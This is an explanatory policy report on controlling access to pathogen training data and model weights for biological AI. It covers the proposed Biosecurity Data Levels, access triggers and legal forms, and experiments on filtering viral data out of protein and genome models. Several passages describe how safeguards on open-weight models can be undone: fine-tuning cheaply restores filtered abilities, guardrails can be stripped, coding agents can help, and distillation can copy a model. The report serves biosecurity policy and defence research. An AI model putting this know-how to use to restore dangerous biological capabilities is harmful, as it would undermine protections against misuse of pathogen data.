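# Controls on access to specialised training data and model weights for high-impact AI

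## What is being controlled, and two ways to write the rule

An AI model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. High-impact AI models are those whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm, including both general-purpose systems such as chatbots and specialised scientific models. Governments and developers can try to limit that harm by controlling who obtains specialised datasets and model weights. A specialised dataset is a collection of data from a single field, such as measured properties of viruses, that gives a model abilities it would not get from general text. Model weights are the numbers produced by training. Anyone with the weights and the code can run, alter and copy the model.

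In medicine, committees at the United States National Institutes of Health already screen requests for human genetic data, but AI mostly lacks controls of this kind. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, report that no legally binding requirement to reduce misuse applies to biological AI tools, the models that learn from biological data to predict or design molecules, sequences or functions. They cite a survey of more than 1,100 such models, fewer than 1.5% of which had any safeguard.

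### From data to weights

A developer starts with code. The code lays out a neural network: layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections, each with a number attached that sets how strongly one node affects the next. Those numbers are the weights, and before training they are arbitrary. Training runs examples through the network and asks for a prediction. A language model predicts the next word in a text. Evo 2, a model of genomes, predicts the next letter of DNA, and its training data ran to about 9 trillion letters, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. An algorithm then measures the error and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

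new weight = old weight − (step size × rate at which the error changes with that weight)

Over billions or trillions of examples, these small shifts store the data's patterns in the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, training the largest models takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new data, costs a small fraction of that. A hospital could fine-tune a general model on radiology images without paying for the original training.

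### What each piece lets a person do

Code alone gives a user the least. Carter and Butchello (2026) explain in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, that an expert can judge the developers' ideas from the code but also needs training data to produce a working model. The basic learning algorithms are also public and are used in every kind of AI. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, expects that export controls will not cover most of these algorithms, even where they cover the finished model.

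A competent person with the dataset, the code and enough computing power can train a model that performs as well as the original. The price of the computers is itself a barrier to reproducing a leading chatbot, but it may not be for a modest scientific model. The dataset can also be used with any model design, including those not yet invented.

The weights and the code to run them are the finished product. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer supplies the complete weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into units the model can process), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. A person who has all this can run the model on private machines, fine-tune it, remove any guardrails and give it to others without anyone else knowing.

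API access keeps the weights on the owner's computers. The user sends a request and receives an output, so the host can log requests, limit their number, block suspicious ones and close accounts. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune the model without receiving the weights. Carter and Butchello add that an API can widen access, since many scientists lack the hardware or skill to run a model themselves. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that a biological foundation model has no concept of intent and cannot refuse a request, so safety depends mostly on external controls.

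Even without access to the weights, a customer can collect a powerful model's answers through an API and train a smaller model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

### Why nobody can recall a copy

Once a developer has posted weights for download, no one can take them all back. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but anyone who saved the file can post it elsewhere. The developer also cannot fix a flaw for every user at once, as the host of a closed model can. It can only publish a new version and hope that people adopt it. Watermarks and fingerprints hidden in a model might help an investigator trace models derived from it, though *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management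 Framework* (2026) finds these signals harder to sustain once users hold the weights.

Datasets are just as easy to copy, and deleting one does not undo the training people have already done with it. A derived model, meaning one trained or fine-tuned on controlled data, may retain in its weights what it learned from that data, so a rule that covers only the dataset leaves a gap. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes to close this gap by keeping the most sensitive data in trusted research environments, which are secure computing facilities where approved users can analyse data but not remove it. The facility would also bar researchers from exporting the weights of models trained there on high-hazard data. The proposal covers only newly created data, and an access rule would come too late for data that is already public.

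### Small models and the right data

GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* treats the amount of computing used in training as a strong predictor of what a chatbot can do, which gives some support to controlling only the largest chatbots. GovAI calls it an open question whether training compute also predicts what biological tools can do, so the case for controlling only the largest of those is less clear.

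A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per weight per item of data. A model with one billion weights that trains on 100 billion letters of DNA would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. In 2023 a United States executive order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if they used more than 10²³ FLOP, which is about 170 times as much as this model would need. The estimate would be the same whether the DNA came from wheat or from viruses that infect people.

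Yet the difference between wheat and viruses is the one that matters for misuse. The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that can infect human cells out of its training data, and the model did worse on human viruses as a result. Developers can also build a model specifically for a dangerous ability. Hanke and colleagues give the example of EVEScape, which was built to predict which viral mutations evade the immune system, an ability that is useful for vaccine design but also open to misuse. *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns about language models too, specifically those with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which increasingly run on cheap hardware.

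Open weights and specialised data are most troubling together, because someone can download a harmless biological model and fine-tune it on viral data. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that if the data needed for such fine-tuning stay under control, developers can release more models openly with less worry. They acknowledge that this assumes dangerous abilities require closely related data. Some models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that Bloomfield and colleagues consider most sensitive. If large models learn to generalise from ordinary sequences, restricting those measurements will achieve less.

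### Two senses of "generic"

The law could control access to data and weights in general, or it could regulate each technology separately. A generic access control applies to data or weights because of what they are or what they make possible, regardless of the model design or product. A technology-specific rule names one technology or application and regulates only that. An example is DNA order screening, in which the company that makes synthetic DNA checks each order for dangerous sequences, regardless of how the customer obtained the design. Generic rules may still work as technology changes, but they risk restricting a great deal of harmless work.

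People use "generic" in two senses, and an argument for one is easily mistaken for an argument for the other. A rule can be generic across fields, with one law covering pathogen data, tools for breaking into computers and patient records. It can also be generic across models within one field, binding the developers of a chatbot, a protein-design model and a genome model alike.

A rule on pathogen data can apply to all kinds of models, but only within that field. The risk tiers that Bloomfield and colleagues propose depend on factors such as whether a model could learn from the data how a virus spreads or escapes immunity, regardless of the kind of model. These definitions do not cover a collection of software flaws, and a lawmaker who wanted to cover those would have to write new definitions with different experts. Success with pathogen data would therefore be weak evidence that a single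 law could work across all fields.

Neither sense settles who must obey the rule, so a rule could be generic across models and still not cover many of the laboratories that train them. United States biosafety guidelines, for example, bind only institutions that take federal research grants. Bloomfield and colleagues want their own rules to cover every scientist, including those in private companies.

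### Four triggers

Any access control needs a trigger, a fact that brings a dataset or model under the rule. The type of data is the easiest trigger to apply early, because developers know what they plan to train on before they spend any money. Hanke and colleagues would use it to decide which biological models need a risk review before development. They concede that data are only a proxy for a model's future abilities, but using them requires less subjective judgement than forecasting those abilities.

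They would also start a review wherever a developer can reasonably expect a dangerous capability. Capability is closer to what people fear. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that tests should look for abilities such as making a pathogen more transmissible, rather than work from a list of named pathogens, because lists go out of date and biotechnology increasingly borrows parts from many organisms. But no one can measure a capability until the model exists, and by then the developer has paid for it and may be eager to publish. Some of the measurements would also need laboratory work with safe stand-in organisms, which few academic groups can afford.

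Training compute is a number that a developer can estimate in advance. It doesn't measure subject matter, so it is the most generic trigger across fields but a poor guide within any one of them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using it as a first filter to select models for closer study, because better data or a better design can raise capability with no extra compute. The American reporting rule for biological models did not last long enough to test this idea, because a new administration revoked the order in January 2025.

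The last trigger is intended use, and export law relies on it heavily. According to SIPRI, catch-all controls can cover unlisted software and technology if they are intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. That could include training data or a trained model from any field. But intended use is hard to prove, and files can cross borders without going through customs, so the authorities depend on audits and digital forensics. Export controls also generally exempt material in the public domain, so they will mostly not cover weights that anyone may download.

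### Three legal forms

The trigger decides what a rule covers. The legal form decides who enforces it, and against whom.

A contract can restrict how the person who signs it uses data or model weights, but it does not bind someone who receives a leaked copy. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) recommends data use agreements, in which users promise to keep to acceptable purposes before they receive a dataset, and notes that some databases of patient data and infectious-disease sequences already require them. Managed access, in which a provider releases material only to users it has verified, usually involves a contract too.

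An access licence is an authority's revocable permission to obtain or transfer controlled data or weights, on conditions that the authority can check. Software developers also call the terms attached to a downloadable model a licence, but those terms are a private contract between developer and user.

A legal duty to protect requires whoever holds the weights or the data to keep them secure from thieves, including disloyal employees. Nobody applies for permission. This form covers theft, which the other two handle badly because thieves don't sign agreements or request licences.

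Any trigger can go with any form, and existing and proposed controls combine them in different ways:

| Case | Object | Trigger | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed risk tiers for pathogen data | New datasets | Type of data | Licence in the upper tiers |
| Human genomic and health data | Datasets | Type of data | Contract, often after a committee's approval |
| Verified access to biological AI tools | Weights and API access | Capability | Contract |
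| United States export licences | Weights and model access | Training compute (for weights) | Licence |
| China's draft export rules | Models trained on sensitive data | Type of data | Licence |
| Duties to protect weights from theft | Weights | Mostly training compute | Duty to protect |
| Rules for one technology | One product or service, such as synthetic DNA | The technology itself | Varies |

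## A proposal to grade pathogen data by risk

Bloomfield and colleagues propose five risk tiers, numbered 0 to 4, called Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). Each level above 0 puts stricter conditions on who may obtain the data and how they may use it. They published the proposal twice in February 2026, first as a four-page article in *Science* and then as a longer workshop paper with draft definitions.

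### From Asilomar to five levels

In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to discuss how to work safely with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. At a summit marking the fiftieth anniversary in February 2025, participants drafted public statements on current problems, including AI in biotechnology. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, more than 100 researchers there endorsed controls on data to stop people using AI for purposes such as building biological weapons. Publishing a statement required far fewer endorsements. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* gives the threshold as 10% of those attending, and Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* gives it as 30 named participants.

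The Asilomar endorsement supports data controls in principle, but it doesn't show agreement on where to set the boundaries between the five levels. Bloomfield and colleagues published those levels a year after the summit and describe them as hypotheses that still need testing. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework itself, but Bloomfield and colleagues don't claim that.

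The levels do address a practical problem. Jassi Pannu, one of the lead authors, told Axios that developers who want to keep dangerous viral data out of their models have no expert guidance on which data to exclude. Some leave out what they guess is risky.

### What each level covers

A dataset's level depends on the kind of virus it describes and what a model could learn from it about that virus. The most restricted data are mostly functional data, meaning laboratory measurements that connect a virus's genetic sequence to what the virus does.

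| Level | What a model could learn | Condition of access | Main safeguards added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything outside the levels below | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants) | Registered account | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
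| BDL-2 | For virus families that could cause pandemics in animals: crossing between species, range of hosts, survival in the environment, evasion of diagnostic tests | Verified identity and institution | Physical security keys, watermarks |
| BDL-3 | For virus families likely to infect people: spread, severity of disease, escape from immunity, resistance to medical treatment | Approval of the particular use | Analysis inside a trusted research environment |
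| BDL-4 | For virus families likely to cause human pandemics: what makes a variant spread better, cause worse disease or escape immunity better than known natural strains | Advance screening, with government review of outputs and control of the resulting models | Recording of where data came from and went, facial recognition |

The access conditions combine the two published versions of the proposal. The workshop paper gives the levels only short labels, such as "use approval" or "pre-screening". *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, describes the fuller conditions in the *Science* article, including the government review at the top level. The conditions are cumulative, so a BDL-3 user must also meet those for BDL-1 and BDL-2.

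The BDL names imitate the biosafety levels, which specify the protective equipment laboratory staff should wear, but an experiment in a level-3 laboratory doesn't automatically produce BDL-3 data.

These rules would not affect most biologists. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast interview from March 2026, Pannu called 99% "a pretty good guess" for the share of biological data in BDL-0. She thought perhaps dozens of laboratories, or fewer, produce data in the top two levels. Both figures are guesses, as she said, because nobody keeps a register of such datasets and governments know little about what private laboratories produce.

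Some of the safeguards are also less ready than the table suggests. Software can flag a user who suddenly downloads far more than usual, or who does so a week before leaving a job, but Bloomfield and colleagues admit that providers lack good records of normal behaviour to compare against. Watermarks are hard to preserve once someone edits the data. Confidential computing uses special hardware to hide data even from the people who run the machines, but Bloomfield and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to keep sensitive data hidden this way throughout a research project.

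### Why there is no list of pathogens

The BDL definitions can place two sets of data on the same human virus at different levels. Genome sequences fall in BDL-1, where a scientist needs only an account, while measurements of how well each variant escapes antibodies fall in BDL-3 or BDL-4. A rule based on the name of the virus would treat both sets alike. The BDL definitions would also cover similar measurements on an unlisted close relative.

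Pannu told The Cognitive Revolution that the United States government already looks out for laboratory experiments intended to make a dangerous virus spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade vaccines. The upper BDLs would extend that concern to data from which a model could learn these properties.

Defining data this way is vague, and it goes against Bloomfield and colleagues' own advice. They criticise existing research policy for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen, because people without the right expertise can't apply that test consistently. But their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all begin with data "reasonably anticipated" to enable an AI system to learn something.

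Under the proposal, a government board would turn the definitions into technical rules that name the virus families, the properties measured and the quantity of data at each level. A scientist could then look up the level instead of forecasting what a future model might learn. But rules that name virus families are still partly a list, and a worrying virus from a family the board had overlooked might escape them until the board next met. The approach is better than a list of pathogens alone because it also takes account of the type of measurement, but the board would still have to keep a list up to date.

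### Why only new data

Pannu told The Cognitive Revolution podcast that removing existing pathogen data from the internet would take a "Herculean effort" and probably wouldn't be worth it. GenBank alone, a public archive run by the United States government, holds more than 40 petabytes of genetic sequence data.

Functional data are scarcer because producing them requires laboratory experiments and trained staff. That makes them a better point of control than code or computing power, which are widely available. Pannu expects much more functional data soon. The American government's Genesis Mission aims to train AI on large scientific datasets, and she named the OpenAI Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub among other funders of new biological data. She wants the rules in place before those projects start publishing measurements of pandemic viruses.

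Because the controls would apply only to new data, their effect would vary widely between levels. At BDL-1 they would do little for years, since a developer could train on the enormous public stock of old genomes instead. The upper levels have more left to protect, although some of their data is already public too. For example, scientists have published a good deal of functional research on SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19.

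### Who would classify and who would enforce

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write the classification rules and revisit them regularly. The lead scientist would classify a project's data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. An institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board, or part of it, would review the more worrying types of experiment. Scientists could appeal to an independent body.

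This design responds to complaints about current American research oversight. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of basic research, has also overseen much of the research it funds, often by delegating oversight to committees at the institutions doing the work. Bloomfield and colleagues think those committees are too close to the work to judge its dangers. They call for deadlines and appeals because NIH decisions on access to human genetic data can take months, and scientists have little chance of overturning a refusal.

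Under the proposal, if Congress moves slowly, NIH would write a first version of the rules for the researchers it funds. NIH did much the same for recombinant DNA in the 1970s, when leading geneticists worked with one of its expert panels on safety guidelines.

Bloomfield and colleagues want their rules to bind private companies as well as universities, but they propose no fine, criminal offence or ban for anyone who breaks them. In *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, a podcast on law and AI, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) discuss enforcement through conditions on NIH grants and through a mandatory federal regime. The obvious penalty for breaking a grant condition is loss of the grant, which would not affect a company without one. A mandatory regime could cover such a company, but Congress would have to write the penalties. The regime would also need a way to find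 companies that never file a classification, since the committee would have nothing from them to check.

Foreign laboratories pose the same difficulty on a larger scale. A dataset posted openly in one country is available everywhere, so Bloomfield and colleagues say the plan can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules. But Rozenshtein and colleagues note that laboratories in the United States generate most of the data that would fall in the upper levels, so American rules alone would cover much of it. Pannu also argued to The Cognitive Revolution that a pandemic virus makes a poor weapon for a state because the state could not easily protect its own people from it. If so, China has as much reason as the United States to keep such data away from small groups and lone attackers.

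### One dataset from plan to model

In a hypothetical case, a university laboratory wants to measure how variants of a human virus escape antibodies, so that vaccine designers can choose better targets.

Before the first experiment, the lead scientist enters the virus family, the property to be measured and the expected amount of data into the Board's tool. The virus family infects people, but the Board doesn't consider it likely to cause a pandemic, so the tool classifies the data as BDL-3. The regional committee agrees. The same plan would have produced BDL-4 data for a family with pandemic potential.

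If evidence emerges years later that the family can cause a pandemic after all, the dataset ought to move up a level. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the Board to revise its rules, but they don't explain how it would reclassify data that scientists were already using.

The university puts the finished dataset in a trusted research environment. A computational biologist at another university applies to train a model that predicts which vaccine targets will keep working as the virus changes. She proves who she is and where she works, describes the project, and signs an agreement to use the data only for that project. Once the reviewers approve it, she sends her code into the environment, which records every job she runs.

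After training, she has a file of weights, and it's unclear whether she could export it. Bloomfield and colleagues would ban exporting the weights of models trained on "high-hazard" data, but they don't say whether BDL-3 data counts. They also mention safety tests that a developer must complete before extracting a model, which implies that some models could be extracted.

Pannu was more definite when she spoke to The Cognitive Revolution. She said anyone sharing a model trained on BDL-3 or BDL-4 data should do so securely, because posting it publicly would undo the control on the data. If the Board followed her advice, the biologist could publish her accuracy figures and perhaps offer predictions through a monitored API, but she could not post the weights for download. Other scientists who wanted to check or improve her model would need their own approval. If she had used BDL-4 data, government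 reviewers would also examine her outputs before release.

### Whether sequences alone are enough

Bloomfield and colleagues base the upper levels on the assumption that cells and organisms are too complex for a model to work out how a virus will behave from its genome alone, so a developer would also need functional measurements. Pannu told The Cognitive Revolution that researchers disagree about this. Some think a model can learn a great deal from sequences if it sees enough of them. Others think sequences are only observations, and that a model must learn causes from experiments in which someone changes a virus and records the result.

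Some existing models predict viral fitness (roughly, how well a virus reproduces and spreads) from sequences alone, which supports the first camp. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* also reports that some experts doubt that leaving out pathogen data does much to limit dangerous abilities, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if models generalise well from sequences.

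That concession matters because the sequences are already public. If models need functional data, the BDLs would restrict scarce data that laboratories mostly have not produced yet. But anyone can already download the important data if sequences are enough, and a rule on new data would then do little to address the problem.

The evidence so far doesn't settle which of these is true. The developers of Evo 2 and of ESM3, a protein model, withheld only viral genomes and proteins, the kind of data that belongs in BDL-1. Their results provide much less evidence about the functional measurements in BDL-3 and BDL-4. Bloomfield and colleagues call for systematic tests that add and remove particular datasets.

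### Delay in an outbreak

Restrictions could do the most harm when a new disease is spreading. The World Health Organization, as cited in *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, considers sharing pathogen genomes essential for detecting and responding to epidemics. Bloomfield and colleagues agree that speed matters and would lift BDL restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. In the *Science* version, they suggest that expert panels could make these exceptions.

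Turner (2026), in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?*, tests that exception against the early weeks of 2020. Scientists shared the first SARS-CoV-2 genome openly on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Turner thinks much of that research would have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. A panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how far the virus would spread, and possibly before its first meeting.

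Turner praises the plan warmly, but his objection is a good one. Its strength depends on how much a short delay would have mattered. Pannu told The Cognitive Revolution that designing the vaccine on a computer was very quick, and that clinical trials, regulation and distribution took far longer. The genome would have been BDL-1 data, open to anyone with an account. Still, a trial can't begin without a candidate vaccine, so a week's delay in January could have made the vaccine available a week later.

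In Pannu's account, vaccine designers knew to target the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, because of earlier research on the related virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak. The exception would also not have covered that research, because scientists did it in the years between outbreaks. Under a BDL regime, approved coronavirus specialists would have had the functional data, but a vaccine team new to coronaviruses would have had to apply for it.

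A government could let restrictions lapse automatically when health authorities report a new outbreak, leaving the panel to decide only whether to restore them. That would meet Turner's demand for a mechanism that doesn't wait for a committee, but it would also permanently release data on a virus just found to spread among people. Approving vaccine and public health laboratories in advance seems better. They could start work at once and the data would stay off the open internet, though some useful laboratories might be overlooked.

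### Cost and the freedom to publish

A secure facility with enough computing power to train AI models is expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply, with user fees going towards its running costs. Pannu argued to The Cognitive Revolution that scientists might gain from it, because they could work with many datasets in one place instead of asking for each separately. She would prefer universities and large research groups, rather than the government, to build these platforms to government standards, because many researchers dislike the state-run ones.

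This answer is fair for an American university but weak for a laboratory in a poorer country, which could face user fees and review by a foreign committee before it could study a virus circulating nearby. Bloomfield and colleagues ask other countries to adopt similar rules but don't propose funding to help them. Critics cited in *Responsible AI in biotechnology* warn that limits on pathogen data could damage international collaboration.

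Freedom of expression gets even less attention. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as a reason for governments to be wary of restricting data, and offer narrow definitions, deadlines and appeals as protection. Yet their plan goes further than the privacy rules it is modelled on. Those rules protect patients from the people who receive their records, whereas a BDL-3 classification would stop a virologist from freely publishing her own measurements even though no patient's privacy would be at stake.

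American practice offers only a partial precedent for this proposal. In 2012 two research groups reported making a deadly bird flu spread between ferrets. Pannu told The Cognitive Revolution that the journals alerted the government and advisers recommended withholding the details. The researchers had broken no law, and both groups published that year. Since then, policy has focused on physical samples, experiments and grant conditions.

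Sherwood-Randall and colleagues contrast biological data with nuclear weapons information. A statute classifies certain nuclear information from the moment it exists, but no such law covers biological data. Congress could pass one, but requiring privately funded scientists to withhold their own results would probably face a constitutional challenge. Bloomfield and colleagues don't make the legal case for such a requirement.

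### Recommendations and adoption so far

In March 2026, Pannu told The Cognitive Revolution that her colleagues were optimistic that policymakers might take up the idea. In August, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found that the United States still had no federal framework for evaluating the risks of biological training data. Neither Pannu nor the Belfer Center named a government or funder that had adopted the BDLs.

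Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend similar controls. NIH would extend the tiered access it already uses for human genetic data to a wider range of biological datasets used to train AI. NIH, the federal standards agency NIST and the security agencies would write common risk tiers, and a central office would set standards, store data and manage access. The office would also cover synthetic data, which AI systems generate to imitate real measurements. Accredited researchers would get faster access to restricted material, and developers of the most advanced AI models would have to disclose which categories of biological data they had trained on.

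The proposal calls for a common system partly to avoid inconsistent access rules. In 2019 there were more than 1,700 biological databases, with different managers and access rules. If each adopts its own tiers, some will restrict harmless data while others leave dangerous data open.

They also regard biological data as a national asset. They want federal review of foreign access to high-risk datasets, and they ask the Department of Commerce to consider export controls on some kinds of training data. In June 2026, members of both chambers of Congress introduced legislation to designate biological data a strategic national resource, which is different from grading the data by danger.

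Bloomfield and colleagues need other countries to restrict their own pathogen data, and they hope for the kind of cooperation that produced the Human Genome Project. But a government may be less willing to help if its scientists have just lost access to American datasets.

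## Whether a model lacks the ability when the data are left out

Controls on pathogen data can reduce risk only if a model trained without the data lacks the ability. Most of the evidence comes from data filtering, in which a developer removes chosen material before training. In the published experiments, that material was mostly viral sequences or text about dangerous biology, not laboratory measurements.

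### Two open models trained without viruses

ESM3 is a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale that learns by filling in hidden parts of proteins. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes three sizes, from 1.4 billion to 98 billion weights. The version for public download is one of the small ones. According to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the developers removed viral data from this version's training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a United States government list of dangerous agents and toxins. They also filtered harmful keywords out of the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

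*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) summarises the developers' finding that the filtering made the open version much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but hardly worse on other proteins.

Evo 2, the genome model, has versions with 7 billion and 40 billion weights. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. They then measured perplexity, which is a score for how badly a model predicts a sequence. If p is the probability that the model gave to each letter that actually came next, then:

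perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. DNA has four letters, so a model that gives each an equal chance has a perplexity of 4. Brixi and colleagues found high perplexity on the excluded viruses, as intended.

Evo 2's predictions of how mutations affect proteins correlated with laboratory measurements for bacterial and human proteins, but not for proteins from viruses that infect people. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* reports that when users prompted the model for viruses excluded from its training data, it produced only random DNA.

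Filtering may not explain all of these poor scores, because a genome model might do badly on viruses even after training on them. Maiwald and colleagues point out that there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with the filtered one.

### The same model with and without viruses

Maiwald and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran that kind of comparison on protein models in October 2026. They trained models with the design of ESM-2, a widely used older one, from scratch at five sizes between 8 million and 3 billion weights. At each size, they trained one model on the full dataset and others on filtered versions. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, which made up 4.8% of the entries. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11%.

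Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins but had little effect on other proteins. At 650 million weights, the narrow filter raised perplexity on viral proteins by about 11% and the wide one by about 17% (converted from the logarithmic scale that Maiwald and colleagues use). Perplexity on other proteins changed by less than 1%.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. In one test, each model ranked mutations by how much they would affect a protein, and the researchers compared the ranking with laboratory results. A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models but by only 0.071 for filtered ones, or 36% as much (margin of error 13% to 60%). On other proteins, the filtered models gained almost exactly as much as the unfiltered ones. Maiwald and colleagues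 cite two other 2026 papers, by Rathi and Radford and by Roland and colleagues, that found the same trend in language models of up to 1.8 billion and 5 billion weights.

The average covers large differences between virus families. At 3 billion weights, filtering cut the mutation score by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV and the only one for which the researchers could be confident of any loss. For the influenza family the cut was 0.018, practically nothing. One likely reason for the difference is that the unfiltered model had less ability to lose on some families. ESM-2 models are weak on viruses in general, and when the task was to predict sequences, filtering did the most damage to the families that the unfiltered model predicted well. A better protein model might lose more on influenza, but Maiwald and colleagues tested only this design. They also trained each version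 only once.

Their results also bear on the dispute over whether a model can work out a virus from related sequences. When they removed only some viral families, the 650-million-weight model got worse mainly on those families and didn't readily make up for the missing data using the viruses it had seen. That favours targeted controls such as the BDL tiers, since restricting data on a few families could weaken models on those families without affecting other virology.

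Another of their results is less encouraging for the upper tiers. They gave the filtered 3-billion-weight model further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its score for ranking viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap with the unfiltered model. Training on a mixture that included viral measurements closed 82%. On a separate set of viral proteins, unrelated to anything in the further training, the two kinds of training closed 33% and 51% of the gap.

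Measurements of harmless proteins, which anyone could obtain under the BDL proposal, can therefore partly substitute for measurements on viruses. It is unclear how far this applies to the most worrying data, because these tests concerned the effects of mutations on single proteins, and a virus's ability to spread between people depends on much more than that.

### Adding the data afterwards

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the lost ability the 7-billion-weight Evo 2 would regain after fine-tuning on excluded data. They fine-tuned one copy on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans and, as a control, another on those of viruses that infect bacteria. Neither copy was trained on SARS-CoV-2.

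| Median perplexity (4 is guessing) | Original Evo 2 | Control copy | Copy trained on human viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 110 human viruses used in fine-tuning | 3.84 | 3.73 | 2.16 |
| 12 other human viruses | 3.83 | 3.73 | 3.55 |

The large improvement was on genomes the copy had already seen, so some of it may be memorisation. On the 12 other viruses, all three versions were close to guessing, and the difference between the two fine-tuned copies was not statistically significant.

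The copy trained on human viruses did better in a second test, picking out mutations that help SARS-CoV-2 escape antibodies. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random escape mutation above a random mutation of another kind, so random guessing would score 0.5. The original Evo 2 and the control did no better than that, while the copy scored 0.59 and the specialised model EVEScape scored 0.8.

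Black and colleagues claim only that fine-tuning can restore risky abilities "to some degree", which seems right. Their figures may be too low, because limited computing power forced them to cut the stretch of DNA the model processes at once from 1 million letters to 4,096. They also tested only prediction and left open whether fine-tuning would help the model write viral genomes. But on the one practical task they measured, the restored model was far worse than an existing specialised tool.

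Maiwald and colleagues found a much fuller recovery, which they could measure properly because they had an unfiltered version of each filtered model. After fine-tuning on the removed proteins, the filtered models matched the unfiltered ones at predicting viral sequences and, on average, at ranking mutations. Their performance on other proteins fell slightly. The computing cost $47 to $79 in the most expensive case. The cost rose with model size, so it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models, though it starts very low.

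The amount of data may explain much of the difference between the two experiments. Black and colleagues used 110 genomes, while Maiwald and colleagues gave back a whole withheld collection of proteins. The models and tests differed too, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is correct, a limit on how much restricted data one user can collect would be useful even without keeping every record secret.

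A filtered model may also contain more information than its outputs reveal. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes tests of Evo 2 that used both the model's ordinary predictions and probes, which are small programs trained to read a model's internal activity. Princeton CITP's summary of that work, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, warns that harmful knowledge may persist inside a filtered model and that common techniques can recover it. If so, high perplexity would not reliably show that a model lacks the knowledge, even before fine-tuning.

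Fine-tuning also takes some skill, which has been a barrier. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that general language models can help remove safeguards from open biological models. GovAI judges that filtering slows or deters adversaries but doesn't block them.

### Language models and dangerous text

Developers of chatbots face a similar problem with text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one on unfiltered text and, for the others, screened the documents for terms common in papers on risky biology.

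The stricter filter removed every document with two or more of those terms, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used a second program to judge the content of flagged documents in the final phase, and so removed only 4.96%. The two-stage screening added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

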